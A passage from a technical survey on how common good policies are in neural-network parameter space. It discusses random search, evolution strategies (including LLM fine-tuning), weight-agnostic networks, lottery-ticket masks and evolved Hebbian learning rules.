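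The genetic algorithm's success is evidence of how often a small mutation improves a network that selection has already favoured, rather than how common good policies are among random networks. With 1,000 offspring per generation, the search will usually advance even if only one mutation in a thousand is an improvement. The mutations also add up. The initial weights in the largest layer have a standard deviation of about 0.011, and after about 30 mutations the accumulated noise is as large as those weights. Stanley and Clune (2017), in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, suggest that search becomes easier in high dimensions because local optima trap it less often. That could be true even if good policies were far too rare to find by random guessing.

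Random search's Atari results are surprising partly because some of the baselines are weak. A3C scored −82 on Enduro, where random joystick moves score 0, so beating A3C there required no skill. The "Const" baseline in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which repeats a single action for the whole game and reports the score of the best such action, would be a better minimum standard, because random networks can easily favour one action on nearly every screen, and a large sample will include many that do.

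Such and colleagues offer another explanation, which is compatible with the first. A network with fixed weights responds to the same screen in the same way throughout an episode, and often responds similarly to similar screens. DQN explores by occasionally taking random actions, which seldom combine into a long, purposeful sequence such as building an igloo. On this account, DQN did badly on Frostbite because it rarely found the large reward, and its low score is not evidence that good policies are common. But consistent behaviour can't fully explain the results, because evolution strategies also test fixed weights for whole episodes and still scored lower than random search on Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing.

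The evidence supports the claim that, on some games, networks that clear a modest threshold are common enough for a search of a billion frames to find them. This is narrower than the claim Such and colleagues make. For human-level play, the experiment only sets upper limits on how common capable networks are.

### Less predictable games and smaller networks

Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions" as a tougher test than idle starts. The emulator sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the previous one, so a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses a repeat probability of 25 percent, and reports that sticky actions drastically hurt a method that exploits the emulator's predictability but not methods such as DQN that learn more robust policies. Such and colleagues used only idle starts,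 and Garbus and Pollack set the repeat probability to zero. Some of the guessed scores may therefore depend on exact timing, and policies that still score well under sticky actions could be rarer.

Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) studied how large an Atari policy needs to be in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*. One program learns to compress each screen into a short binary code, and a network of 6 to 18 neurons, with no hidden layer, turns the code into an action. The largest of these networks have about 3,000 connections. The networks scored 4,600 on Phoenix, higher than the evolved deep networks in the comparison, and 1,250 on Qbert, but only 300 on Frostbite and 320 on Seaquest, both below random search. Games stopped after 1,000 frames, which limited the scores.

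These results suggest that much of a 4-million-weight network deals with reading the screen, and that the decisions can be simple. That would fit the wide tolerance that random search revealed on Frostbite. The results don't measure the density of good policies, because Cuccu and colleagues evolved their networks over 100 generations and trained the compressor along the way. One could measure it by drawing random weights for the small network while keeping a trained compressor fixed.

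### Why a short list of seeds is not a volume

Such and colleagues also found a compact way to store their evolved networks, as lists of random seeds. A seed is a starting number from which a computer always generates the same random numbers, so one seed recreates the initial network and one more recreates each mutation. At 28 bits per seed, a network 100 mutations from its start takes up about 350 bytes, while 4 million weights at 32 bits each take up 16 million bytes. This method compressed the final Atari networks by a factor of 8,000 to 50,000.

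The list of seeds records the mutations that produced a network, so its short length isn't evidence that the network is simple or belongs to a large region of good solutions. Any other sequence of 100 mutations has a list of the same length, even if it ends at a useless network. A randomly guessed network needs only one seed, whether it plays well or never moves. The method also can't compress a network trained by gradient descent, even one that computes the same policy as an evolved network, because gradient descent doesn't produce a list of seeds.

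The length of the seed list also doesn't measure how much selection took place. Each mutation seed takes 28 bits, but keeping 20 networks out of 1,000 amounts to less than 6 bits of selection per generation. Adding up the selection bits across generations still wouldn't give −log₂ p, because the networks in each generation are offspring of earlier winners rather than fresh draws from the initial distribution.

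## Random search that learns from its trials

The genetic algorithm that played Frostbite used each generation's scores only to choose 20 parents and discarded the other 980 networks. Evolution strategies also learn from the bad trials. They test many small random changes to one set of weights, then move the weights toward the changes that raised the return and away from those that lowered it.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to deep networks. Starting from weights θ, each round goes as follows:

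1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each with one standard normal entry per weight.
2. For each vector, run an episode with the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the change, and record the return Rᵢ.
3. Replace θ with θ + (α/nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.
4. Start the next round from the new θ.

Salimans and colleagues test each change in both directions, θ + σε and θ − σε. Each pair of tests moves the weights along ε in proportion to the first return minus the second. Suppose a network has two weights and ε is (1.0, −0.5). If adding the change gives a return of 30 and subtracting it gives 20, the pair raises the first weight and lowers the second by half as much. If the returns are equal, the pair has no effect.

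Averaged over many pairs, the step follows the gradient, or direction of steepest rise, of the smoothed return

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)].

This is the average return of the policies that such noise produces around θ. It has a slope even where R jumps, for instance where a tiny change in one weight flips an action.

On simulated robots, the method matched the performance of TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. It needed up to ten times as much experience as TRPO on the harder tasks and as little as a third as much on the simple ones. It beat A3C on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28.

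On some Atari games, random changes to the standard network tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues added virtual batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each unit using statistics from a fixed set of screens. This made untrained networks more sensitive to small differences between images, so the same kind of random change produced more varied play.

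### Linear policies that walk

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* simplifies the method further. Mania, Guy and Recht removed the hidden layers, so that a single matrix M turns the observations into commands for the robot's joints. Their algorithm, augmented random search, starts with every weight at zero. Each round tests N random matrices δ in both directions and applies the update

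M ← M + (α/bσ_R) Σ (R₊ − R₋)δ.

R₊ and R₋ are the returns from adding and subtracting a small multiple of δ. The sum includes only the b directions with the highest values of max(R₊, R₋), and σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns in the sum. Dividing by σ_R matters because returns vary more as training goes on. Without it, steps on one task would have been a thousand times as large at round 300 as at the start.

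The last addition rescales each observation by its running mean and standard deviation. This has the same effect as adding wider noise to the weights whose observations vary little. Without it, Mania and colleagues could not train the Humanoid, their most complex robot. The rescaling hardly changes which policies the matrix can express, so training succeeded because of the change in the shape of the noise.

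They tested the algorithm on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, a simulated body has to move forward. The table compares the average number of episodes the algorithm needed to reach a threshold with the results of two gradient-based methods, natural gradient and TRPO. Natural gradient also trained linear policies here, while TRPO trained neural networks.

| Task | Threshold | Augmented random search | Natural gradient | TRPO |
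|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

The reported figures make augmented random search look somewhat better than it is. They are averages over three random seeds, using the version of the algorithm and the settings that did best on those same seeds, and they leave out the episodes spent on tuning. Mania and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest that a fair count would include those episodes.

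They then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. The search succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the tasks, but only 20 percent on Walker2d. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more rounds. Others had settled on behavior that no small change improved.

### Standing still for a reward

On four of the tasks, the return includes a bonus for every timestep on which the robot hasn't fallen. The Humanoid gets 5 points per timestep, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 timesteps earns it almost 5,000. If it falls forward at the very end, it gets more than 5,000. Earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for this task. A policy that only stands still passes the first and is just a little short of the second, so Mania and colleagues chose 6,000.

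The bonus also led the search to robots that stood still for a thousand steps, because the first attempts at walking usually end in a fall, which forfeits the rest of the bonus. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. The robot and the policy's weights were the same in both cases, but without the bonus, small changes to the weights that led toward walking increased the return.

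Even a policy that reaches the 6,000 threshold may not walk normally. Some runs produced Humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Salimans and colleagues had also found policies that walked sideways or backwards, gaits they never saw with TRPO. The solution density at 6,000 includes all of these gaits, so it would overstate how common ordinary walking is.

### Why success doesn't mean that good policies are common

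A linear Humanoid policy turns 376 observations into 17 commands, so it has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights. Suppose the search region is a ball in this space, and the good weights fill a smaller ball with the same centre and half the radius. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power d. A uniform random guess would therefore succeed with probability 2^−6392, or about one in 10^1924. Even if the smaller ball had 99 percent of the radius, the chance would be only about one in 10^28.

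A search that follows the slope could still get there quickly. Suppose the return has no noise and rises steadily toward the centre, and the search starts at the outer edge. With N random directions, where N is much smaller than d, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true slopes is only about N/d, so the two are nearly perpendicular. A step of the best possible length then multiplies the distance to the centre by √(1 − N/d). Halving the distance takes about 1.4d/N rounds of 2N episodes each, or about 2.8d episodes regardless of N. For 6,392 weights, that is about 18,000 episodes.

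The 142,600 episodes that the real search needed therefore do not measure the density of good Humanoid policies. That density may be far higher than in this example, because many of the weights may hardly affect the gait, or it may be too low for guessing ever to succeed. The search needed so few episodes on Swimmer that guessing might work there too, but testing that would require independent draws.

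Oller and colleagues likewise argue that if a search learns as it goes, its performance can hardly be an unbiased measure of a task's difficulty. They reject the name "random search" for such methods.

The results show that some linear policies perform these tasks well. The best Humanoid policy averaged a return of 11,600, the highest that Mania and colleagues knew of in the literature. The results also show that, once the bonus is removed, a search starting from zero weights can usually improve gradually until it reaches a policy that moves well. On Walker2d, however, most runs did not reach the threshold.

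### Policies that survive random changes

The success of evolution strategies is poor evidence about density, but the method favours regions with more volume. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that the method maximises the average return over a cloud of weight settings of fixed width σ. A very good policy surrounded by bad ones gives a low average, so the search tends to miss it.

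Lehman and colleagues first showed this on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, the return rises along a path that narrows. Ordinary gradient ascent follows the path to the end, while evolution strategies with wide noise stop partway, because further along too much of the cloud would fall off it. Another is a hill with a flat hole at its summit, where the return is zero. With wide noise, the search centres its cloud on the hole because the surrounding ring gives the best average, even though the weights at the centre are among the worst available.

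They then tested the idea on the Humanoid, using networks with two hidden layers and about 167,000 weights. They took ten policies with returns near 6,000 from each of evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and added Gaussian noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the value used to train the evolution strategies. They ran each noisy copy for 100 episodes. The robustness score was the median return of the noisy copies divided by the return of the original.

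This score is closely related to solution density. A score of 0.8, for example, means that half of the networks drawn from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights keep at least 80 percent of the trained policy's return.

Policies from evolution strategies had significantly higher scores than those from the other two methods. TRPO's policies came second, although TRPO never adds noise to the weights. The genetic algorithm could not train with noise of 0.02, because mutations that large too rarely preserved what a network could already do. It needed noise about a ninth as large. This space therefore contains wide regions of good policies, but many good policies lie outside them.

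One weakness of the comparison is that every network received noise of the same absolute size, which would have favored networks with larger weights, whichever method produced them. The scores also measure the region around individual policies, not the total volume of good ones. Many narrow regions could together hold more volume than the few wide ones that evolution strategies find.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) challenges the distinction that Lehman and colleagues draw between the two methods. Finite differences estimate a slope by comparing the return before and after a change to the parameters. The paper proves that the two methods' estimates converge as the number of trials grows. But it uses the same wide noise for both, whereas Lehman and colleagues compare wide noise with tiny changes. Evolution strategies' preference for robust regions comes from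 the width of the noise, so more trials don't remove it.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the update converges to the ordinary gradient if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. The total length of the noise vector is about σ√d, so the cloud then contracts toward a single point. How strongly the method favours volume therefore depends on σ, which the experimenter usually chooses to improve performance.

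### Fine-tuning language models

A language model is also a policy. It observes the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested only 30 random changes per round, whereas earlier work had tested 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

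Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must use basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the test with two of the same models and found GRPO ahead. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model and found evolution strategies slightly ahead. The table gives some of the Countdown accuracies, in percent.

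| Source | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6 | 74.5 |

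Most of the disagreement is about GRPO. On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored almost the same in both papers, while GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies was therefore probably due in part to a weak GRPO baseline. All three papers found that evolution strategies can work with 30 trials per round and billions of weights, so that finding is better established.

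In the ball example, if all 4 billion dimensions mattered equally, halving the distance to the centre would take billions of trials, but Hoy and colleagues used only 3,000 to 9,000 per task. The return must therefore depend on far fewer directions than there are weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this low "intrinsic dimension" may explain their result.

Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example in which adding weights doesn't make the problem harder. Feeding every input to a linear model twice doubles the number of weights, but evolution strategies take exactly the same course as before if the noise and the step size are halved. Good weights don't become rarer either, apart from the change of scale.

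Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights. After training on Countdown, the distance was 1.00 for GRPO and 87 for evolution strategies. Nearly all of the movement under evolution strategies was a random walk in directions that made little difference to the task. Their theory puts the squared length of such a walk at α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d is the number of weights, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of trials per round. With a step size of 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 trials per round, the predicted distance is 87, which matches the measurement. After 400 rounds on four different tasks, the predicted distance was 173 and the measured distance was 173.00.

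The two trained models lay in almost perpendicular directions from the starting point, yet Hoy and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy when they tested points on the straight line between the two models. The region of good weights for a single task therefore extends a long way from the pretrained model in most directions. This is evidence of a large volume of good weights around weights that training had already made useful, which is the same region that one-shot guessing explores.

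*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) finds that, during fine-tuning, the method moves the weights 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. In the ball example, the ratio is √(d/N), which gives nearly the same value for d = 7 billion weights and N = 30 trials. The paper argues that the irrelevant movement is harmless as long as the random part of each step is small enough that the curvature of the return doesn't matter.

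*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but reaches the opposite conclusion, that direct use of evolution strategies on large language models is "ineffective and unstable" because the updates are mostly perpendicular to the best direction. The results of Qiu and colleagues and of Hoy and colleagues count against the general claim. A mostly perpendicular step can still improve performance as much as a direct one if the perpendicular part doesn't reduce performance.

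Evolution strategies may worsen performance on other tasks, however. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent over four tasks with evolution strategies, but ended at 78.3 percent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. Directions that are flat for one task need not be flat for others, so the region of good policies shrinks as "good" covers more abilities.

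When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, GRPO without a sufficient penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but evolution strategies never did. They also explain this difference by robustness, suggesting that a policy that exploits the reward in this way seldom has other high-scoring policies around it, so a method that averages over nearby policies will avoid it. Adding noise to the weights of both kinds of policy and measuring how much reward each one keeps would test this directly.

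*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a model of 0.5 billion weights, runs with 8 or 16 trials per round got worse late in training, while runs with 32 or 64 kept improving. For models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the choice between 16, 32 and 64 trials per round made much less difference.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces such failures to the reward. If answers are only right or wrong, a small change to the weights often leaves the score unchanged, and below a certain number of trials almost no pair gives a usable signal. Rescaling the scores in each round, as Qiu and colleagues do, can make this worse, because with only two trials the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, however small the real difference was.

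Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical by replacing each full noise matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Each trial then changes the layer in a very restricted way, but the sum over many trials can change it in any direction.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, note that these thinnest changes all lie in a set with zero volume in the full space of matrices. They calculate that the slope estimate at this width still has only about 0.1 percent more sampling variance than with full noise, provided the return is locally close to linear. A search that draws all its trial changes from such a set doesn't need good weights to fill a large share of the space.

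With this method, Sarkar and colleagues tested up to 1,048,576 changes per round and trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic. The model reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network trained with gradient descent. They found that training from scratch required testing many changes per round, so the 30 trials that are enough for fine-tuning depend on starting from a pretrained model.

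## Networks that work with one shared random weight

Evolution strategies change a network's weights but not its architecture. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) instead searched for architectures that perform a task when every connection has the same weight, over a wide range of values for that weight. Some of the networks they found can swing up a pole or drive a car with a single weight picked at random. But the random weight covers only a tiny part of parameter space, and the architectures came from a long search, so these results don't show that good policies are common in that space.

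### Searching over architectures

Gaier and Ha wanted to know how much of a solution an architecture can hold by itself. The obvious test is to draw all the weights at random many times and average the returns, but a space with dozens or hundreds of dimensions needs far too many draws. With one shared weight there is only one number to vary, and a handful of values cover its range. Their search adapts NEAT, an older algorithm that evolves wiring and weights together, and leaves out the weights:

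1. Start with a population of sparse networks. They have no hidden units and only a quarter or a half of the possible connections from inputs to outputs, depending on the task.
2. Run each network with all its connections set to −2, then −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and average the returns.
3. Rank the networks. In 80 percent of cases, rank them by average return and number of connections, where fewer is better. In the other 20 percent, use the average return and the return at the best single weight.
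4. Pick parents, favouring those with high ranks, and alter them in one of three ways: insert a hidden unit into an existing connection, add a connection, or change a hidden unit's activation function.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new population.

The activation function turns a unit's summed input into its output. The search could choose among ten, including the sine, Gaussian, step and absolute-value functions. Gaier and Ha suspect that this variety was essential, because such functions can express relationships like symmetry and repetition without precise weights.

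"Weight Agnostic Neural Networks" tests the method on three tasks. CartPoleSwingUp begins with the pole hanging down, so the cart has to swing it up before balancing it, which no linear policy can do. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses randomly generated terrain. In CarRacing, a car follows a random track seen from above. A separately trained program compresses each image to 16 numbers before the network receives it.

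The table gives average returns over 100 trials. The random weights come from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, and the conventional networks are designs from earlier work.

| Task | Network | Weights | Independent random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPoleSwingUp | Evolved | 52 | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| CartPoleSwingUp | Conventional | 71 | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
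| BipedalWalker | Evolved | 210 | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| BipedalWalker | Conventional | 2,804 | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| CarRacing | Evolved | 245 | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| CarRacing | Conventional | 867 | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

On the swing-up task, the evolved network averaged 515 with one random shared weight but 57 with independent random weights. Training each weight separately raised its score to 932. With the best shared weight, the policies were passable. The pole balanced after a few swings, the robot walked inefficiently, and the car cut corners. In *Exploring Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) show a walker with only 44 connections and acknowledge that a shared weight doesn't perform as well as individually learned ones.

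The swing-up networks are small enough to trace by hand. Units that invert the cart's position push it back toward the centre of the track. Another unit applies a Gaussian function to the pole's angular velocity, so it pushes the cart sideways most strongly when the pole is still. As the cart nears the edge, the centring units push back, and the change of speed swings the pole. The sideways push weakens as the pole speeds up, so the cart snaps back and the pole swings up. This works over a wide range of weights because it depends on the two pushes opposing each other, not on their exact strength. Balancing evolved later and is less reliable when the weight varies, but if the pole falls, the network swings it up again.

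### A line through parameter space

The score of 515 is an average over points on the line where all the swing-up champion's weights are equal. That line has no volume in the network's 52-dimensional parameter space, so the score doesn't measure the network's solution density.

Gaier and Ha discovered by accident how much sharing the weight matters. They had little success when they first searched for architectures that would work with independent random weights. Then the method seemed to succeed, with "poles balanced and walkers walking", because a bug gave every connection the same random value. Trying to understand this result changed their approach.

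"Weight Agnostic Neural Networks" reports that the size of the weights isn't critical but their consistency is, especially consistency of sign. For example, if two connections are joined by a tanh unit, the sign of the whole path is the product of the two weights' signs, because tanh reverses the sign of its output when its input changes sign. This product is positive when the weights are equal, whether both are 1 or both are −1. If the weights are independent, it is negative half the time, and in the cart-pole task a path that should push the cart toward the centre then pushes it off the track.

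If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all 52 have the same sign is 2^−51, or about one in two quadrillion. The first sign can be either, and the other 51 have to match it. This shows how unusual the line is, but it doesn't estimate the density of good policies, because the network may need only some of the signs to agree. If any 40 of the 52 were enough, the chance would be about one in 7,800. Some connections may also have no effect on the return, and the sign of a Gaussian unit's only input makes no difference, because the Gaussian function is symmetric.

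The results with independent weights suggest that partial agreement sometimes helps. The 100 trials averaged 57 with a spread of 121. If that spread is a standard deviation and no trial scored below zero, at least one trial scored above 310 and at most six reached 515. The density of policies that score at least 515 could therefore be a few percent or practically zero. Finding out would require drawing many more sets of independent weights and counting how many reach that score.

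Good settings also extend some way from the line. In limited tests on the swing-up task, Gaier and Ha added separate Gaussian noise to each weight and found no large difference until the noise was very strong. The good region around the line therefore has a positive volume, but it still takes up very little of a 52-dimensional space. Suppose the network works whenever all its weights are within 0.5 of one another. The chance that 52 independent draws between −2 and 2 are that close together is less than one in 10^44. If good settings make up a sizeable share of the space, nearly all of them must be far from the line.

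The tolerance comes from the search. When Gaier and Ha fixed the shared weight at a single value, such as 0.7, the search was faster and the final score better, but the network failed completely when the weight was changed to 0.6. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which language models directly wrote the weights of game-playing networks. Adding noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights greatly reduced the networks' success, mainly by disturbing weights that had been exactly zero. The region of good policies around these networks is therefore extremely thin.

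### Where the selection took place

The evolved networks need no weight training, but evolving them took a lot of selection. The swing-up search kept a population of 192 networks for 1,024 generations, or about 197,000 evaluations. The walker search made about 983,000 evaluations (480 networks for 2,048 generations) and the car search about 66,000 (64 networks for 1,024 generations). Some of these evaluations may have been repeat tests of the same architecture.

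Gaier and Ha ran each search nine times and kept the best network from the nine runs, so the swing-up champion came from nearly 1.8 million evaluations. Each evaluation tested six weight values, for a total of more than 10 million episodes. As with other adaptive searches, this count doesn't measure how common good architectures are. The search fitted the wiring and activation functions to the task, much as training fits weights.

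### How far an architecture can shift the prior

The experiment shows that architecture can greatly change the prior over policies. In the shared-weight test on the swing-up task, the evolved network averaged 515 and the conventional network averaged 7, although the shared weight came from the same distribution for both. Even the best shared weight gave the conventional network only 8. Practically none of the shared weight values give the conventional network a useful policy, while a large part of their range lets the evolved network swing the pole up.

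Results with independent random weights are more relevant to solution density, and they show smaller differences between the networks. The evolved network averaged 57 on the swing-up task, compared with 21 for the conventional network. The scores were −46 and −129 on the walker, and −69 and −82 on the car. The clearest gain is on the walker, where a fall carries a large penalty, so the evolved network may just have fallen less often. All these averages are far below the scores of trained networks.

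Training nearly removed the gap. The evolved network finished slightly ahead on the swing-up task and slightly behind on the other two. Training found good policies for the conventional networks even though they had performed poorly with random weights.

Architecture also matters outside control tasks. Gaier and Ha evolved a network with 1,849 connections to classify handwritten digits. With a random shared weight, it averaged 82 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 percent for a conventional network with random weights. Architectures designed by people can also help. *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (Gallicchio and Scardapane, 2020) describes work in which convolutional networks with random weights outperformed some hand-crafted features on several audio tasks, but did significantly worse than the same networks after training.

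### Choosing which random weights to keep

A network can also perform well with independent random weights if a search selects which ones to use. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every connection a score and used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores but never the weights. The result is a mask, a list of which connections to keep and which to switch off.

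They tested this on ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark. Their largest network had 69 million random weights, of which the mask kept 30 percent. It classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, as many as a network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all the weights of the larger network raised this to 78.1 percent.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist by treating each one as a random guess. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork has weights close enough to those of a good network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. Subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent trials, but the formula shows how much S matters. There are about 2^61,000,000 ways to keep 30 percent of 69 million connections, so by this reasoning we can expect a good subnetwork even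 if q is as small as 2^−60,000,000.

The mask can therefore contribute up to 61 million bits of selection, whereas guessing reached 1,164 points on Frostbite with 16 to 18 bits. When the mask keeps nearly all the connections, it selects almost nothing, and the network's answers are close to random. A mask also works only with the random weights that gradient descent chose it for, whereas Gaier and Ha's architectures work over a range of shared weights.

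Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) formally proved the existence argument in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target ReLU network with bounded weights and any chosen error, a sufficiently wide random network twice as deep as the target will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output stays within that error of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. The required width grows only polynomially with the target's size and the desired precision.

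The proof matches the target's weights one at a time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target has 50 weights and a random connection has a 1 percent chance of being close enough to any one of them. Guessing all 50 at once succeeds with probability 10^−100. But if the large network has 1,000 candidates for each weight, the chance that any of the 50 lacks a match is only about 0.2 percent. The mask can pick each match separately, just as a search that flips one sign at a time can find a combination that random guessing would almost certainly miss.

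The theorem holds for any target, including a policy that drops the pole immediately, so it isn't evidence about whether good policies are more common than bad ones. It also doesn't make good subnetworks easy to find. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the best mask in every case. In practice, *Double-Scoring* (2026) extracts good subnetworks reliably, using about as much computation as ordinary training. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theory to attention, a central component of language models.

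Most of this work concerns classifiers. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) applied masks to policies and learned a separate mask for each task over the same random weights. Masks that only switch connections on or off worked well in mazes and video games. But on ten robot-manipulation tasks their total success score was only 20, against 247 for masks that could also multiply each weight by a learned positive number. Masks of this second kind can give a weight any size and leave only its sign random, so the method is close to ordinary weight training.

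Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, did the opposite: they chose connections at random and trained their weights. Fine-tuning a random 1 percent of the weights in pretrained models worked as well as or better than fine-tuning all of them. Different random subsets all succeeded, although they overlapped no more than expected by chance. This suggests that many different small sets of weights are enough for fine-tuning, but training still had to find their values.

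### Evolving the neurons or the learning rule

Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, kept all the connection weights random and evolved the units. In the simpler version, each unit multiplies its input by one evolved number and adds another before applying tanh. In the fuller version, each unit has six evolved numbers, which also give it a small memory of earlier steps. On the swing-up task, the two versions scored 892 and 916, close to the 922 scored by a network of the same size with evolved weights.

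Multiplying a unit's input by a number is equivalent to multiplying all its incoming weights by that number, so even the simpler version changes the effective weights. It can't change the ratios among the weights into a single unit. For the swing-up task, the simpler version had 396 evolved numbers, compared with 9,089 for the network with evolved weights. The selected settings again come from a surface with zero volume in the full parameter space, but unlike Gaier and Ha's line, this surface depends on the random weights.

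Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved rules that change the weights while the agent acts. Each connection has its own rule. At every step, the weight between units i and j changes by

Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the outputs of the two units. Evolution strategies chose the five coefficients η, A, B, C and D for every connection. Each episode began with fresh random weights, and the agent received no reward signal while it acted.

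The table compares what each method selected for CarRacing.

| Method | What stayed random | What the search selected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaier and Ha | One shared weight | Wiring and activation functions, 245 connections | 375 |
| Pedersen and Risi, simple units | All connection weights | 1,686 numbers in the units | 820 |
| Pedersen and Risi, units with memory | All connection weights | 5,218 numbers in the units | 822 |
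| Najarro and Risi | Starting weights | 456,640 rule coefficients | 872 |

The comparison is loose because the methods processed the images differently. Gaier and Ha used a trained program to compress the images, while Pedersen and Risi passed them through convolutional layers whose weights were also random.

Najarro and Risi's network drove the car well from a new random start in each of 100 episodes. This doesn't show that almost any random weights can drive the car, because the starting weights soon change. In a second experiment, with a four-legged robot, the weights needed 30 to 80 updates before they worked well. When Najarro and Risi replaced the evolved coefficients with random ones, the weights showed no clear pattern.

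A rule can override the random starting weights through the coefficient D, which changes the weight by the same amount at every step, whatever the two units are doing. The starting weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so if this change were 0.01 per step, the total change would be larger than any starting weight after 11 steps. The evolved coefficients can therefore hold much of the information that would otherwise be in trained weights.

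The rules can also produce different weights in different circumstances. Najarro and Risi evolved the robot's rules on an intact body and on one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them with the left front leg damaged instead. The robot travelled 452 units on average with the evolved rules and 68 with fixed evolved weights. The fixed weights did better on the two bodies used during evolution.

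## Estimating the volume when guessing would take too long

For large networks, random guessing often gives only an upper bound on the solution density. Training often reaches a good region that guessing would never hit, so researchers have trained networks to find such a region and then measured its shape.

### Training in a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how many numbers a training method has to be free to adjust. They start from a random network with D weights, θ₀, and set

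θ = θ₀ + Pz.

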